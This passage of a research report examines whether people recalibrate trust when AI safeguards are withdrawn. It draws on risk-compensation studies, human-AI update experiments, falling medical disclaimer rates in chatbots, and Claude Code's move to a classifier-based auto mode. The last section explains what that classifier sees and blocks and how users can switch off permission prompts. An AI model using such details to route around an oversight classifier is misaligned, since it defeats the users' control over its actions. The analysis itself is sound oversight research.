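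Anti-lock brakes may also have helped less than track tests suggested. The British research organization TRL found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew about the system. TRL suggested that some drivers could not use the brakes effectively, perhaps because they did not press the pedal hard enough. That explanation is weaker for professional taxi drivers. In the United States, NHTSA reported that an apparent increase in single-vehicle crashes almost completely offset the brakes' benefit. Faster driving could cause such crashes, but drivers could also swerve off the road because the brakes let them keep steering.

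Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working and learn to rely on them in traffic, but few ever experience how well their steering column absorbs a crash. If people compensate mainly for protection they notice, the Munich result is easier to believe than Peltzman's, since several of the features he studied work only in a crash. The Munich trial could not show whether drivers become cautious again after losing the brakes, because it compared drivers with and without them and did not remove them from anyone who was used to them.

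### Sweden's change to right-hand traffic

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967. Accidents fell and then returned towards their earlier level. In Wilde, Robertson and Pless's *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, which sets out arguments for and against the theory, Wilde argues that drivers in countries that made this switch overestimated the new danger at first and drove more carefully until they learned that the roads were safer than they had thought. *Risk homeostasis* reports a similar pattern in Iceland.

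The government had also run a large publicity campaign to prepare drivers and lowered speed limits around the time of the change. Some people may have avoided driving for a while. Any of these could have reduced accidents even if nobody adjusted to a target level of risk, and there was no way to observe what would have happened in Sweden without the switch. The return to earlier accident levels fits Wilde's theory, but it would also happen if drivers learned the new rules and the special measures ended.

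The Swedish case is still a useful example of caution prompted by an obvious change, since every driver knew the date and could see traffic coming from the other side. But the drivers did not lose a protection, so their experience can't show how people respond when one is withdrawn. If Wilde is right about the cause, a well-publicized withdrawal could make people too cautious at first and less cautious later, even if the system stays the same.

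### Whether caution returns

Compensation varies between protections. A Belgian road safety centre, Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), reviewed the research and concluded that changes in behaviour sometimes offset the benefits of safety measures. The offset may have been complete in Munich, if the brakes worked as well as expected, but it was far from complete for helmets. Researchers compared two people on the same motorcycle, one with a helmet and one without, to remove differences in speed and riding style, and found that helmets reduced the risk of death by 34%. About half of riders wore a helmet even where no law required it, yet state helmet laws still reduced deaths by 27%, which leaves little room for compensation.

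The best evidence that riders become more cautious after repeal is a 1986 analysis, which found that the extra deaths faded over time. But that might also have happened because people rode motorcycles less or because road safety improved generally. There is no clear sign that the extra deaths faded after later repeals. Florida had 274 motorcyclist deaths in 2001, 301 in 2002 and 358 in 2003, although these totals also reflect more riders and a national increase.

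In the late 1970s, 28 states dropped their helmet requirements for adults or for everyone. Adams (1983), in *Public Safety Legislation and the Risk Compensation Hypothesis*, questioned how much could be learned from these repeals, noting that the case against them rested mainly on one NHTSA report to Congress. The Temple University page describes a later review of 69 studies, in which repeal consistently led to less helmet use and more deaths and injuries. This is strong evidence that riders did not fully offset the lost protection by riding more carefully, but most of the studies did not measure how people rode.

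The deaths also don't show that riders misjudged the danger. A person may know that riding without a helmet is riskier and accept the added risk because they enjoy it more.

Riders know whether they are wearing a helmet, yet they seem to have compensated for less than half of the protection they lost. Users of an AI system may not know that a safeguard has ended, and if they don't, they have no reason to compensate.

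## Experiments on whether people revise their view of an AI that has changed

Several research groups have changed an AI while people were using it, or repeatedly asked people how accurate they thought it was, to see whether their beliefs and behaviour changed to match. These experiments resemble the withdrawal of an AI safeguard more closely than studies of helmets or cockpits do. But the researchers changed the AI itself, not a safeguard that blocked or checked it. The results can therefore show whether people keep an outdated view of an AI, but not whether a safeguard gave them a false one.

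### A more accurate AI that made its users do worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may keep trusting the AI on these patients and make wrong decisions about them.

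Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's view of the AI if, wherever the user trusts the AI and the old version was right, the new version is right too. Developers can't track what every user believes, so the researchers also define a score that leaves the user out:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

A score of 100% means that the update introduced no new errors.

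To measure the effect of such updates, the researchers paid online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. A player who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The player could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. The researchers set the true answers at random, so players could not learn to spot defects. They could learn only which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

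Marvin started at 80% accuracy, and the researchers raised this to 85% halfway through the 150 rounds. Some players got a compatible update, which added no new errors. Their Marvin might now be wrong only on small blue squares, for example. Others got an incompatible update, after which Marvin made mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly. Players with the compatible update did better than players whose Marvin never changed. Players with the incompatible update did worse, even though their Marvin was more accurate. They had to learn a new pattern of errors, and their performance fell after the update and then levelled off.

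The game's payments show how large the loss can be. Suppose Marvin is wrong on 20 of every 100 objects, all of them blue squares, and a player has learned to accept every answer except those about blue squares. The player keeps doing this after the update.

| Marvin | Accuracy | Compatibility score | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
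| Before the update | 80% | – | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| After, with no new errors | 85% | 100% | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| After, with 5 new errors | 85% | 94% | 75 | 5 | $2.20 |
| After, with 15 new errors | 85% | 81% | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |

A player who learned the new pattern perfectly would earn $3.40 in all three cases after the update. Staying too cautious after the compatible update therefore costs 20 cents, while staying too trusting after the worst update costs $3.20. The difference is large partly because the researchers made mistakes expensive to imitate high-stakes work.

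### Withdrawal as an incompatible update

The definition also covers a withdrawn safeguard if we treat the AI and its safeguard as a single product. When a developer stops blocking harmless questions, the product gains right answers and loses none, so the change is compatible. Users who don't notice the change only miss out on help. When a developer removes a check that stopped harmful acts, the product starts to fail in cases it used to handle safely. Users who trusted it in those cases are in the same position as the doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example.

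Such a change would barely lower the compatibility score. In the earlier example of the coding agent, 999 of 1,000 sessions are harmless with the safeguard, and 990 are harmless after it is removed. The score is 990 ÷ 999, or 99.1%, even though users now see ten times as many harmful sessions. Because the score gives every case the same weight, it is a poor measure of rare and serious failures.

Among ordinary updates, incompatibility may be common. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved every model, but the compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. At 40%, the new model got 60% of the old model's correct cases wrong. The researchers then changed the training so that it penalized new errors:

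total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old model got right

A developer can raise λ to make an update more compatible. Up to a point, this reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it noticeably. These models were much simpler than those behind today's chatbots, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a chatbot update creates new errors.

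### Whether people notice a silent change

Users might adapt better if they could tell when an AI had changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested this with 252 people who tried to identify the subjects of portraits from the American Civil War. A face-recognition model suggested possible matches, and participants decided which showed the same person. Each participant did eight searches, and each search used either a Microsoft model from 2017 or a more accurate one from 2021, chosen at random.

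After each search, participants compared the model with the one in the previous search. Their judgments about whether it had changed were correct 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of those where it hadn't. Nearly every search used a new portrait, so participants may have mistaken differences between portraits for differences between models. They also knew that the model might change, because the researchers kept asking about it. Ordinary users aren't asked, so they would probably notice changes even less often.

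Participants rated the newer model as more accurate, at an average of 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, against 18 for the older one. They also scrolled through about 12 fewer results per search with the newer model, partly because it returned far fewer results. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to their behavior. Those who believed it spent no more time on the search than the others and looked at only about two more results.

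People can therefore adjust to a better or worse AI without noticing the change, as long as they can see its quality each time they use it. They could with the face-recognition models, because every search produced candidates to inspect. Users of the coding agent would not see its quality each time, because even without its safeguard it does no harm in 99 of 100 sessions.

### How often feedback changes a belief

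*The Belief Update Gate* is a reanalysis of an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each person answered ten questions of each type. For every question, they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

People did not change their stated belief in 67.3% of the 7,200 rounds, and they changed it by less than five points in another 9.1%. Among people who started a round with the same belief and then changed it, the new belief was about 19 points higher after a right answer than after a wrong one. People were more likely to change their belief when the result surprised them.

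The researchers compared these changes with a Bayesian benchmark, which treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations:

new belief = (S × starting belief + right answers) ÷ (S + right answers + wrong answers)

S is the number of observations the starting belief counts as. Someone who starts at 70% with S = 10 should move to 72.7% after one right answer, or to 63.6% after one wrong answer. On average, participants' estimates moved about half as far as the benchmark, with a slope of 0.49. When the researchers counted only the rounds in which the estimate changed, the slope rose to 0.95. They present this higher slope as a description, not as proof that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention, because it leaves out the rounds in which nobody appeared to learn.

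People can revise a belief without changing the number they report. Someone who thinks in steps of five or ten would not report a rise from 70% to 72.7%. Rounding is a weaker explanation for people whose estimate never changed in 30 rounds. The feedback they received was as surprising as everyone else's, yet they finished about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, as far off as they had started. The other participants narrowed their error from about 31 points to 21. Some of those who never changed their estimate may have learned something without bothering to report it, so what they did with the AI also matters.

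There is little evidence on whether people who lose confidence in an AI then use it less. In one experiment, people changed their stated belief about the AI in 30% of the rounds in which they used its answer and in 33% of those in which they didn't. These similar rates don't show whether a loss of confidence was followed by less use. The researchers report that the original analysis found that people's stated beliefs were related to their reliance on the AI, but they did not model the two together in the reanalysis.

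The AI was new to these participants, so they had no long record to overcome. Even someone who follows the formula perfectly will adjust slowly after a long period with a safeguard. Suppose a user of the coding agent saw 1 harmful act in 1,000 protected sessions and has not heard that the protection ended. After another 1,000 sessions and 10 more harmful acts, the user will estimate the rate at 11 in 2,000, or 0.55%, when the true rate is now 1%. A user who knew when the protection ended could discard the first 1,000 sessions and estimate the rate correctly.

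### Accepting updates that make an AI worse

Comparing the old and new versions directly should make a change easier to judge. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people help train an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then offered the ready-made version that best fitted their corrections. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

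A control group received only a text notice of each update, which the system installed automatically. The other participants watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them play on the board the participant had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the versions' scores differed most.

Some updates lowered the agent's average score across 18 boards. In those cases, people who watched the corrected board chose the better, earlier version only 42% of the time. People who watched the board with the largest difference chose it 73% of the time.

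Solomon and colleagues attribute such mistakes to people's tendency to assume that feedback always helps. But participants may also have reasoned well from misleading evidence. In the control group, 74% of the updates improved the agent on the corrected board, but only 65% improved its average performance across all the boards. Someone who saw the agent improve on the one board in front of them had good reason to keep the update, and masking can mislead people in the same way.

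Participants had little sense of which display had helped them more. They found the corrected board and the most revealing board about equally satisfying as explanations, and thought the corrected board better showed how their feedback had changed the agent.

At the end, participants decided whether they or their agent would play one more game for a bonus. Those who had watched the most revealing boards chose the agent most often, but only their difference from the random-board group was statistically significant. They were also the only group whose choices reflected the agent's quality, since those who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves.

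### Missing evidence that trust persists

Solomon and colleagues write that users often keep trusting an AI after an update has reduced its performance. This would be direct evidence of an outdated belief, but the study they cite, a paper by Zhang and others from a 2020 conference on intelligent user interfaces, is hard to trace. Its title does not appear in *25th IUI 2020*, the list of that conference's papers in the computer science bibliography dblp, and other papers occupy the pages they give. They also cite a paper by Bansal and others, on how explanations affect people who work with an AI, for a similar claim. Until somebody finds the Zhang study, the claim deserves no weight.

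There is better evidence that people's stated trust in an AI can change while their use of it stays the same. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) asked online workers to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default, with advice from an AI. Halfway through, they updated the AI so that its explanations changed by different amounts for different groups, though all groups received the same recommendations. Participants noticed the new explanations, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often participants followed the advice.

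In the loan task, where people have some knowledge of their own, stated trust rose or fell depending on whether the new explanations agreed with that knowledge. Participants' reliance on the advice did not change with their trust. This behaviour was more sensible than their answers about trust, because the advice was equally good in every group. A company that surveyed its users after withdrawing a safeguard could likewise record a fall in trust that had no effect on how people used the product.

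Wang and Yin also cite earlier work in which a good first impression was crucial to developing trust and novices expected an AI to correct its own errors over time. If users apply that expectation to safeguards, they may take a withdrawal as a sign that the system has improved, even when the developer removed the safeguard only to make the product faster. None of the experiments described so far tested this.

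People may also fail to regain trust that an AI now deserves. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves studied situations where the AI knows things the user doesn't. They point out that users who can't judge whether an answer is right may not recover their trust when the AI improves.

### An experiment that varied warnings

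None of these researchers removed a warning, a refusal or an approval step while people were using the AI. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* comes closest because it varied what people learned about an AI's weaknesses, but each participant received only one version. In October 2025, 418 people in Britain looked at an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, including a score for how likely each was to be a melanoma. One group first saw that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the score. Four other groups received introductions without this warning.

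Only the warning reliably affected how closely people's judgments of individual cases matched the AI's performance. Their judgments did not get steadily more accurate as they worked through the 15 cases. The set of cases people saw explained substantially more of the variation in their answers than the introduction did.

This suggests that withdrawing such a warning might matter less than what users experience afterwards. But people who saw a warning before it was withdrawn may think differently from people who never saw one. They may remember the warning, or they may take its absence to mean that the developer has fixed the problem. The researchers could have tested this by showing the warning beside each of the first seven cases and then removing it for half the participants.

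### From changed abilities to withdrawn safeguards

The danger that Bansal and colleagues identified should also apply to real products. If users rely on an AI in certain cases and it starts to fail in those cases, they will be worse off until they change their habits. This follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on who the users are or how simple the task is.

Players probably adapted faster than users of deployed AI systems would. In the 75 rounds after the update, a Marvin with 85% accuracy made about 11 mistakes, and players who accepted a wrong answer lost money immediately. A coding agent that does harm in 1% of sessions would take about 1,100 sessions to do harm 11 times. Its users may also discover the damage days later, or never connect it to the agent.

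Participants in these experiments had little to do besides judge the AI, and some earned a bonus for judging it well. Programmers have other work, and people in the gauge experiment noticed failures less reliably when they had other tasks. But programmers also have more to lose than a few cents, so they may check important work more carefully. Expertise may help too. Wang and Yin cite research in which people who knew enough about a subject adjusted their trust as an AI's performance changed. The experiments with paid volunteers therefore can't show whether professionals would adapt faster or more slowly.

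Length of use is another difference. Solomon and colleagues' participants typically finished in about 25 minutes, while people may use a product with a safeguard for months. Those users would have more time to form habits before the safeguard is withdrawn and to correct them afterwards.

Mohanty and colleagues' finding that people can fail to notice a new face-recognition model applies to some safeguards better than others. A programmer who has clicked "approve" twenty times a day will notice when the requests stop. Someone whose chatbot used to refuse a question has to ask again to find out that it no longer does. A classifier that runs in the background and rarely blocks anything is closest to the models in the study, because users would see no difference on the day the developer switched it off.

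## The disappearance of medical disclaimers from chatbot answers

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind the original ChatGPT, includes a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" in about a quarter of its answers to medical questions. Models released in early 2025 include one in about 1% of answers. Unlike the safeguards described so far, a disclaimer doesn't block errors, so users see the same errors with or without it. If people trust chatbots differently once disclaimers disappear, it must be because they no longer see the warning or because they infer something from its absence.

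### The fall in text answers

For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models from five companies. They based the questions on common internet searches, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. They asked every model each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

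| Models released in | Number of models | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | 26.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | 16.5% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The earliest rate comes from a single model, and one Google model accounts for most of the 2024 average. The other eight models from 2024 averaged a little over 1%, so most of the decline had already happened by then. The decline is not just a result of testing different companies in different years, because the rate also fell within each company that had models from more than one year. It dropped from 26.3% to zero at OpenAI, from 57.2% to 2.1% at Google, from 7.3% to 1.8% at Anthropic and from 6% to zero at xAI.

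GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, 27.3% of those about symptoms, 13.7% of those about emergencies, 9.6% of those about test results and 0.3% of those about medication. At those rates, someone who asked ten questions about mental health would almost certainly see a disclaimer, while someone who asked ten about medication would have about a 3% chance, so many early users saw no disclaimers even before they disappeared from chatbot answers.

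Sharma and colleagues ran all their tests between February and April 2025 through the interface that software developers use, so they compared older models with newer ones but did not record what people saw on their screens in each year. Their count also leaves out notices that apps display around answers. ChatGPT and Gemini still show a line such as "AI can make mistakes", according to Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. The warnings that largely disappeared were the specific ones inside answers.

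Notices outside the answer can also be easy to miss. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory criticized Google for not making the warnings on the AI summaries above its search results prominent enough.

### Medical images and the link with accuracy

Sharma and colleagues also showed image models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

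| Model | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 34% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Grok Beta (2023) | 22.2% | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 57.2% | 54.1% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

The reported average rate of disclaimers on images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match the paper's own table, in which the four 2025 models average about 10%. Three companies had nearly stopped using disclaimers on images, but Google had not, and its rate for chest X-rays was higher in 2025 than in 2024.

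The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 11.7% of its answers about mammograms, the August version in 1.7% and the November version in none. Users had little reason to notice the change, since all three versions were called GPT-4o.

More accurate image models tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64 across the models). The correlation was strongest for mammograms, at −0.70, and was not statistically significant for chest X-rays or skin conditions alone. Newer models may be both more accurate and less likely to include disclaimers, so this doesn't show that companies dropped the warnings because the answers had improved. The correlation also compares different models, but a user deciding whether to believe a particular answer would need to know whether the same model makes fewer mistakes when it leaves out the disclaimer.

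The models included disclaimers more often when an image looked more serious, although a serious finding does not necessarily mean that the answer is unreliable. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, included a disclaimer for 52% of the most suspicious mammograms, compared with 34% of all mammograms.

Sharma and colleagues could not tell what caused the decline, because companies do not publish how they build such features. A company may have decided to drop the disclaimers, or the disclaimers may have faded as a side effect of training for something else. Drawing on the published version of the study, Morton reported in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* that no consistent, enforceable rule required companies to keep them.

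### Chatbots still tell people to see a doctor

Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, found far more caution by counting referrals as well as disclaimers. In July 2025, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 each answered 227 real patient questions about undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised the patient to consult a medical professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse.

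Grok 3's results show how much the definition of a disclaimer matters. The model included no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' tests, yet 89% of its answers in Reis's study told the patient to see a doctor. Sharma and colleagues also asked about matters such as drug interactions, where the need for a referral is less obvious. Even so, a model can stop saying that it is not a doctor and still advise people to see one.

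"I am not a doctor" is about the source of the answer, whereas "see a doctor" is about the patient's symptoms and is advice a human doctor might also give over the phone. A user who sees only the second message may conclude that the chatbot has assessed the case competently and found it serious enough for an appointment. This is conjecture, because neither study asked users what they thought.

The chatbots gave more urgent referrals for more urgent cases. For the most urgent questions, 156 of 160 answers told the patient to see a professional without waiting for the symptoms to change. But GPT-4o, Claude and Grok also gave this advice for most cases that a doctor and a psychologist had judged suitable for self-care. A patient can't learn much from advice that appears in nearly every answer, and Reis notes that it could send people to doctors unnecessarily.

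In Sharma and colleagues' tests, disclaimers were generally rarer in text answers than in answers about images. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 test on low back pain, found the reverse, with disclaimers in 82.8% of 250 text answers but only 28% of 50 answers that involved images. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 included none in their image answers, although each gave only five. The text figure is so much higher than Sharma and colleagues' that the 2026 test probably used a broader definition of a disclaimer.

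Whether a chatbot gives a disclaimer also depends on how the request is worded. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* tested models on questions about Kawasaki disease and found that one style of prompt produced disclaimers or referrals in around 70% of answers. Another style produced them in only 1.3% of answers from GPT-4o and 6.7% from Claude 3.5. Two people using the same chatbot in the same week could therefore have formed different ideas of how often it gives warnings.

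### How much a disclaimer changes trust

In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 500 American adults read the same five health conversations with a chatbot. For 116 of them, the only warning was the line "AI can make mistakes". The others first read a series of cards that described particular risks and gave examples of bad answers.

The cards reduced average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks reduced it more than cards about AI risks in general. But participants who read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, averaging 3.85 out of 5 against 3.97 for the others. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but few explained how they would do it.

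Participants who knew least about AI trusted it most when they saw only the standard line, and the cards reduced trust most in this group. If a detailed warning especially restrains these users, losing it may also affect them most. However, the cards were much longer than a sentence in a chatbot's answer, and every participant saw some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show what happens when a short disclaimer disappears.

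In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people who rated short texts about finance, health and AI, some of which had no disclaimer. Respondents scored how strongly the disclaimer had influenced them, and gave an average of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was none. The averages for texts with disclaimers were only slightly higher, at 3.23 to 3.40. A missing disclaimer can't influence anyone, so the question probably measured something else, such as general caution. One respondent trusted the AI more because they took the disclaimer as a sign that it knew its limits. If many people react this way, removing disclaimers could reduce trust, but a single comment is very little evidence of that.

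Larger studies give mixed results. *But it sounded confident* varied the accuracy and tone of a chatbot's medical advice and whether it carried a disclaimer. Accuracy had by far the strongest effect on trust. The disclaimer's effect on whether people would seek a second opinion depended on the medical scenario. Reis cites *Always Check Important Information!*, a set of three experiments on AI-written scientific texts, as evidence that disclaimers may hardly change how readers see AI content. Reis also cites *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, a voice assistant experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

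Even a direct instruction to be sceptical may not help people catch errors. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which some participants were told to distrust an AI and check each piece of its advice. The instruction helped them perform better in only one experiment, and overall they did slightly worse than people who had received only information about the AI.

### Overtrust in AI medical answers

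People may trust AI medical answers heavily whether or not a disclaimer appears. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 patient questions from an online medical service and had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, answer them. Four physicians judged the answers' accuracy. The researchers then showed 300 people samples of these answers and of doctors' answers in three experiments.

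In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source:

| Source of answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Likelihood of following the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

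The low-accuracy answers scored about as well as the doctors' answers, and the small differences between those two groups could be due to chance.

The "low accuracy" group could include answers that no physician had marked inaccurate, since three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer there. The physicians may also have been biased against AI answers. Three of them rated AI answers below doctors' answers when they knew the source, whereas six others who didn't know found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of what looks like overtrust may therefore have been reasonable trust in adequate answers. Participants were also only imagining themselves as the patient, and real patients might check more carefully.

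The third experiment comes closest to testing a disclaimer. Participants were told at the start that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, but the labels were assigned at random. They trusted accurate AI answers more if they thought a doctor had written them. For low-accuracy answers, the "doctor" label made no significant difference to trust, so telling people that the advice came from an AI did little to protect them from inaccurate answers.

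According to MIT Media Lab, Pat Pataranutaporn, who worked on the study, later warned in the Guardian that missing disclaimers can lead people to trust health information too easily. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

### Whether a missing disclaimer implies a sound answer

One reason to expect overtrust is the implied truth effect, in which people take a missing warning as a sign that an item is true. In the second headline experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told participants in advance that unchecked headlines would carry no label. Even so, 38.3% of participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps thought unstamped headlines had passed a check.

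GPT-3.5 Turbo created similar conditions by including disclaimers in many answers about mental health and almost none about medication. Users who took a missing disclaimer as a sign that an answer was reliable would have felt safest asking about drug interactions, where a wrong answer can be dangerous.

Whether that inference is sound depends on how well disclaimers track errors. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and 26% carry a disclaimer:

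| Disclaimers | Share of wrong answers with one | Share of right answers with one | Chance that an answer without one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to errors | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| More common on wrong answers | 50% | 20% | 13.5% |
| Removed | 0% | 0% | 20% |

If disclaimers are more common on wrong answers, a user can reasonably trust answers without them a little more. Once the company removes all disclaimers, a user who still does this will think that 13.5% of answers are wrong when 20% are. But if the company has meanwhile reduced errors to 10%, the same user will trust the chatbot too little.

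The limited evidence suggests that disclaimers are a poor guide to errors. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no linear relation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers about ten fictional eye emergencies were potentially harmful and how often they carried a disclaimer, though ten cases are too few to be conclusive.

The effect applies less well when warnings disappear entirely, because it depends on a contrast between items with warnings and items without them. A person who started using chatbots in 2025 may never have seen a disclaimer in an answer. That person resembles the control group in the headline experiments, who saw no warnings and so had nothing to infer from their absence.

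In the experiments, people believed headlines with a warning less than the control group did, and headlines without one slightly more. If removing every warning returns people to the control group's level, those who used chatbots earlier should now trust answers about mental health more and answers about medication slightly less. But users who remember the disclaimers and assume they would still appear when needed might trust all the answers more. No experiment has tested either prediction.

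### The case for dropping disclaimers

A disclaimer that made sense for an unreliable model may be too pessimistic for a better one. Zhou and colleagues' cards lowered trust without making people more confident about when to rely on the AI. If most answers are good, a warning with that effect could drive people away from useful help. People may also stop noticing a sentence they have read many times, in which case removing it would do little harm.

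Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows that companies removed disclaimers at the right time. Sharma and colleagues linked disclaimers to accuracy only for images, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one in their answers about images, however serious the finding. A model can also improve on average and still make dangerous mistakes about particular drugs or symptoms. The argument about repetition is weakest for the early models, because GPT-3.5 Turbo left disclaimers out of most of its answers, so many users would not have seen them often enough to start ignoring them.

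A company could replace the routine disclaimer with a warning that appears only when an answer is likely to be wrong or particularly risky. This would tell users more, but it would also bring back the implied truth effect, in which answers without a warning seem more accurate because others have one. If the company could identify only some of the errors, this would mislead users about the rest.

### The people who saw the change

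None of these researchers measured the same people's beliefs before and after disclaimers disappeared from the chatbots they used. Zhou and colleagues showed participants the warnings only once and called for studies of repeated use. The voice assistant researchers also called for studies of how people's attitudes and reactions to warnings change over time.

Researchers could survey long-time users today about whether they remember the disclaimers and what they think the removal means, but the answers would not reliably show what those users believed in 2022. Even if a survey had followed them since then, it would be hard to isolate the effect of removing the disclaimers, because chatbot answers improved over the same years and people heard much more about AI from other sources.

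Researchers could run an experiment comparing people who lose a safeguard, keep it or never have it. This would be easier with disclaimers than with most safeguards, because researchers can delete a disclaimer without changing the rest of the answer. If they put disclaimers only on answers about some topics, they could also test whether removing them changes people's trust in answers about the other topics.

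## Coding agents that stopped asking for approval

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for permission before most of these actions. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place, and in August it began making this mode the default. This replaced one safeguard with another. The permission prompts may have given users false confidence. Users may also not know what the classifier misses, and may be unprepared to judge a command when the program asks them again. Nobody appears to have asked users what they believed, though there is plenty of data on what they clicked.

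### How the classifier replaced the prompts

*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of the change, calls the old default "purposefully conservative". Users had to approve every file change and every shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. To avoid the interruptions, they could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes work to set up, or turn off the prompts with a setting named "dangerously-skip-permissions".

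As Anthropic explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the new mode treats different actions differently:

| Action | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching project files | Runs without a prompt | Runs without a check |
| Editing files inside the project | Prompt | Runs without a check |
| Most other actions, such as shell commands | Prompt | Classifier decides |

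Anthropic exempted edits inside the project because programmers can review them with version control, software that tracks changes to code.

The classifier first runs a quick check that flags any action that might be dangerous, then a slower check of only the flagged actions, which removes most false alarms. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so a plausible excuse or a planted instruction can't influence it directly.

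According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier by default blocks sending sensitive data to outsiders, changing live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It allows routine work, such as installing software the project already lists. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the classifier stopped Claude from granting full administrative control.

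When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Approving the action resumes auto mode.

Auto mode began as an optional preview for customers on the Team plan. On August 14, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or VS Code. It shows a notice the first time this happens, and users can switch back to manual approval with a keystroke, so this withdrawal was much more visible than most.

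### What the approval rates show

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed before starting work, and Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approved individual commands by reflex.

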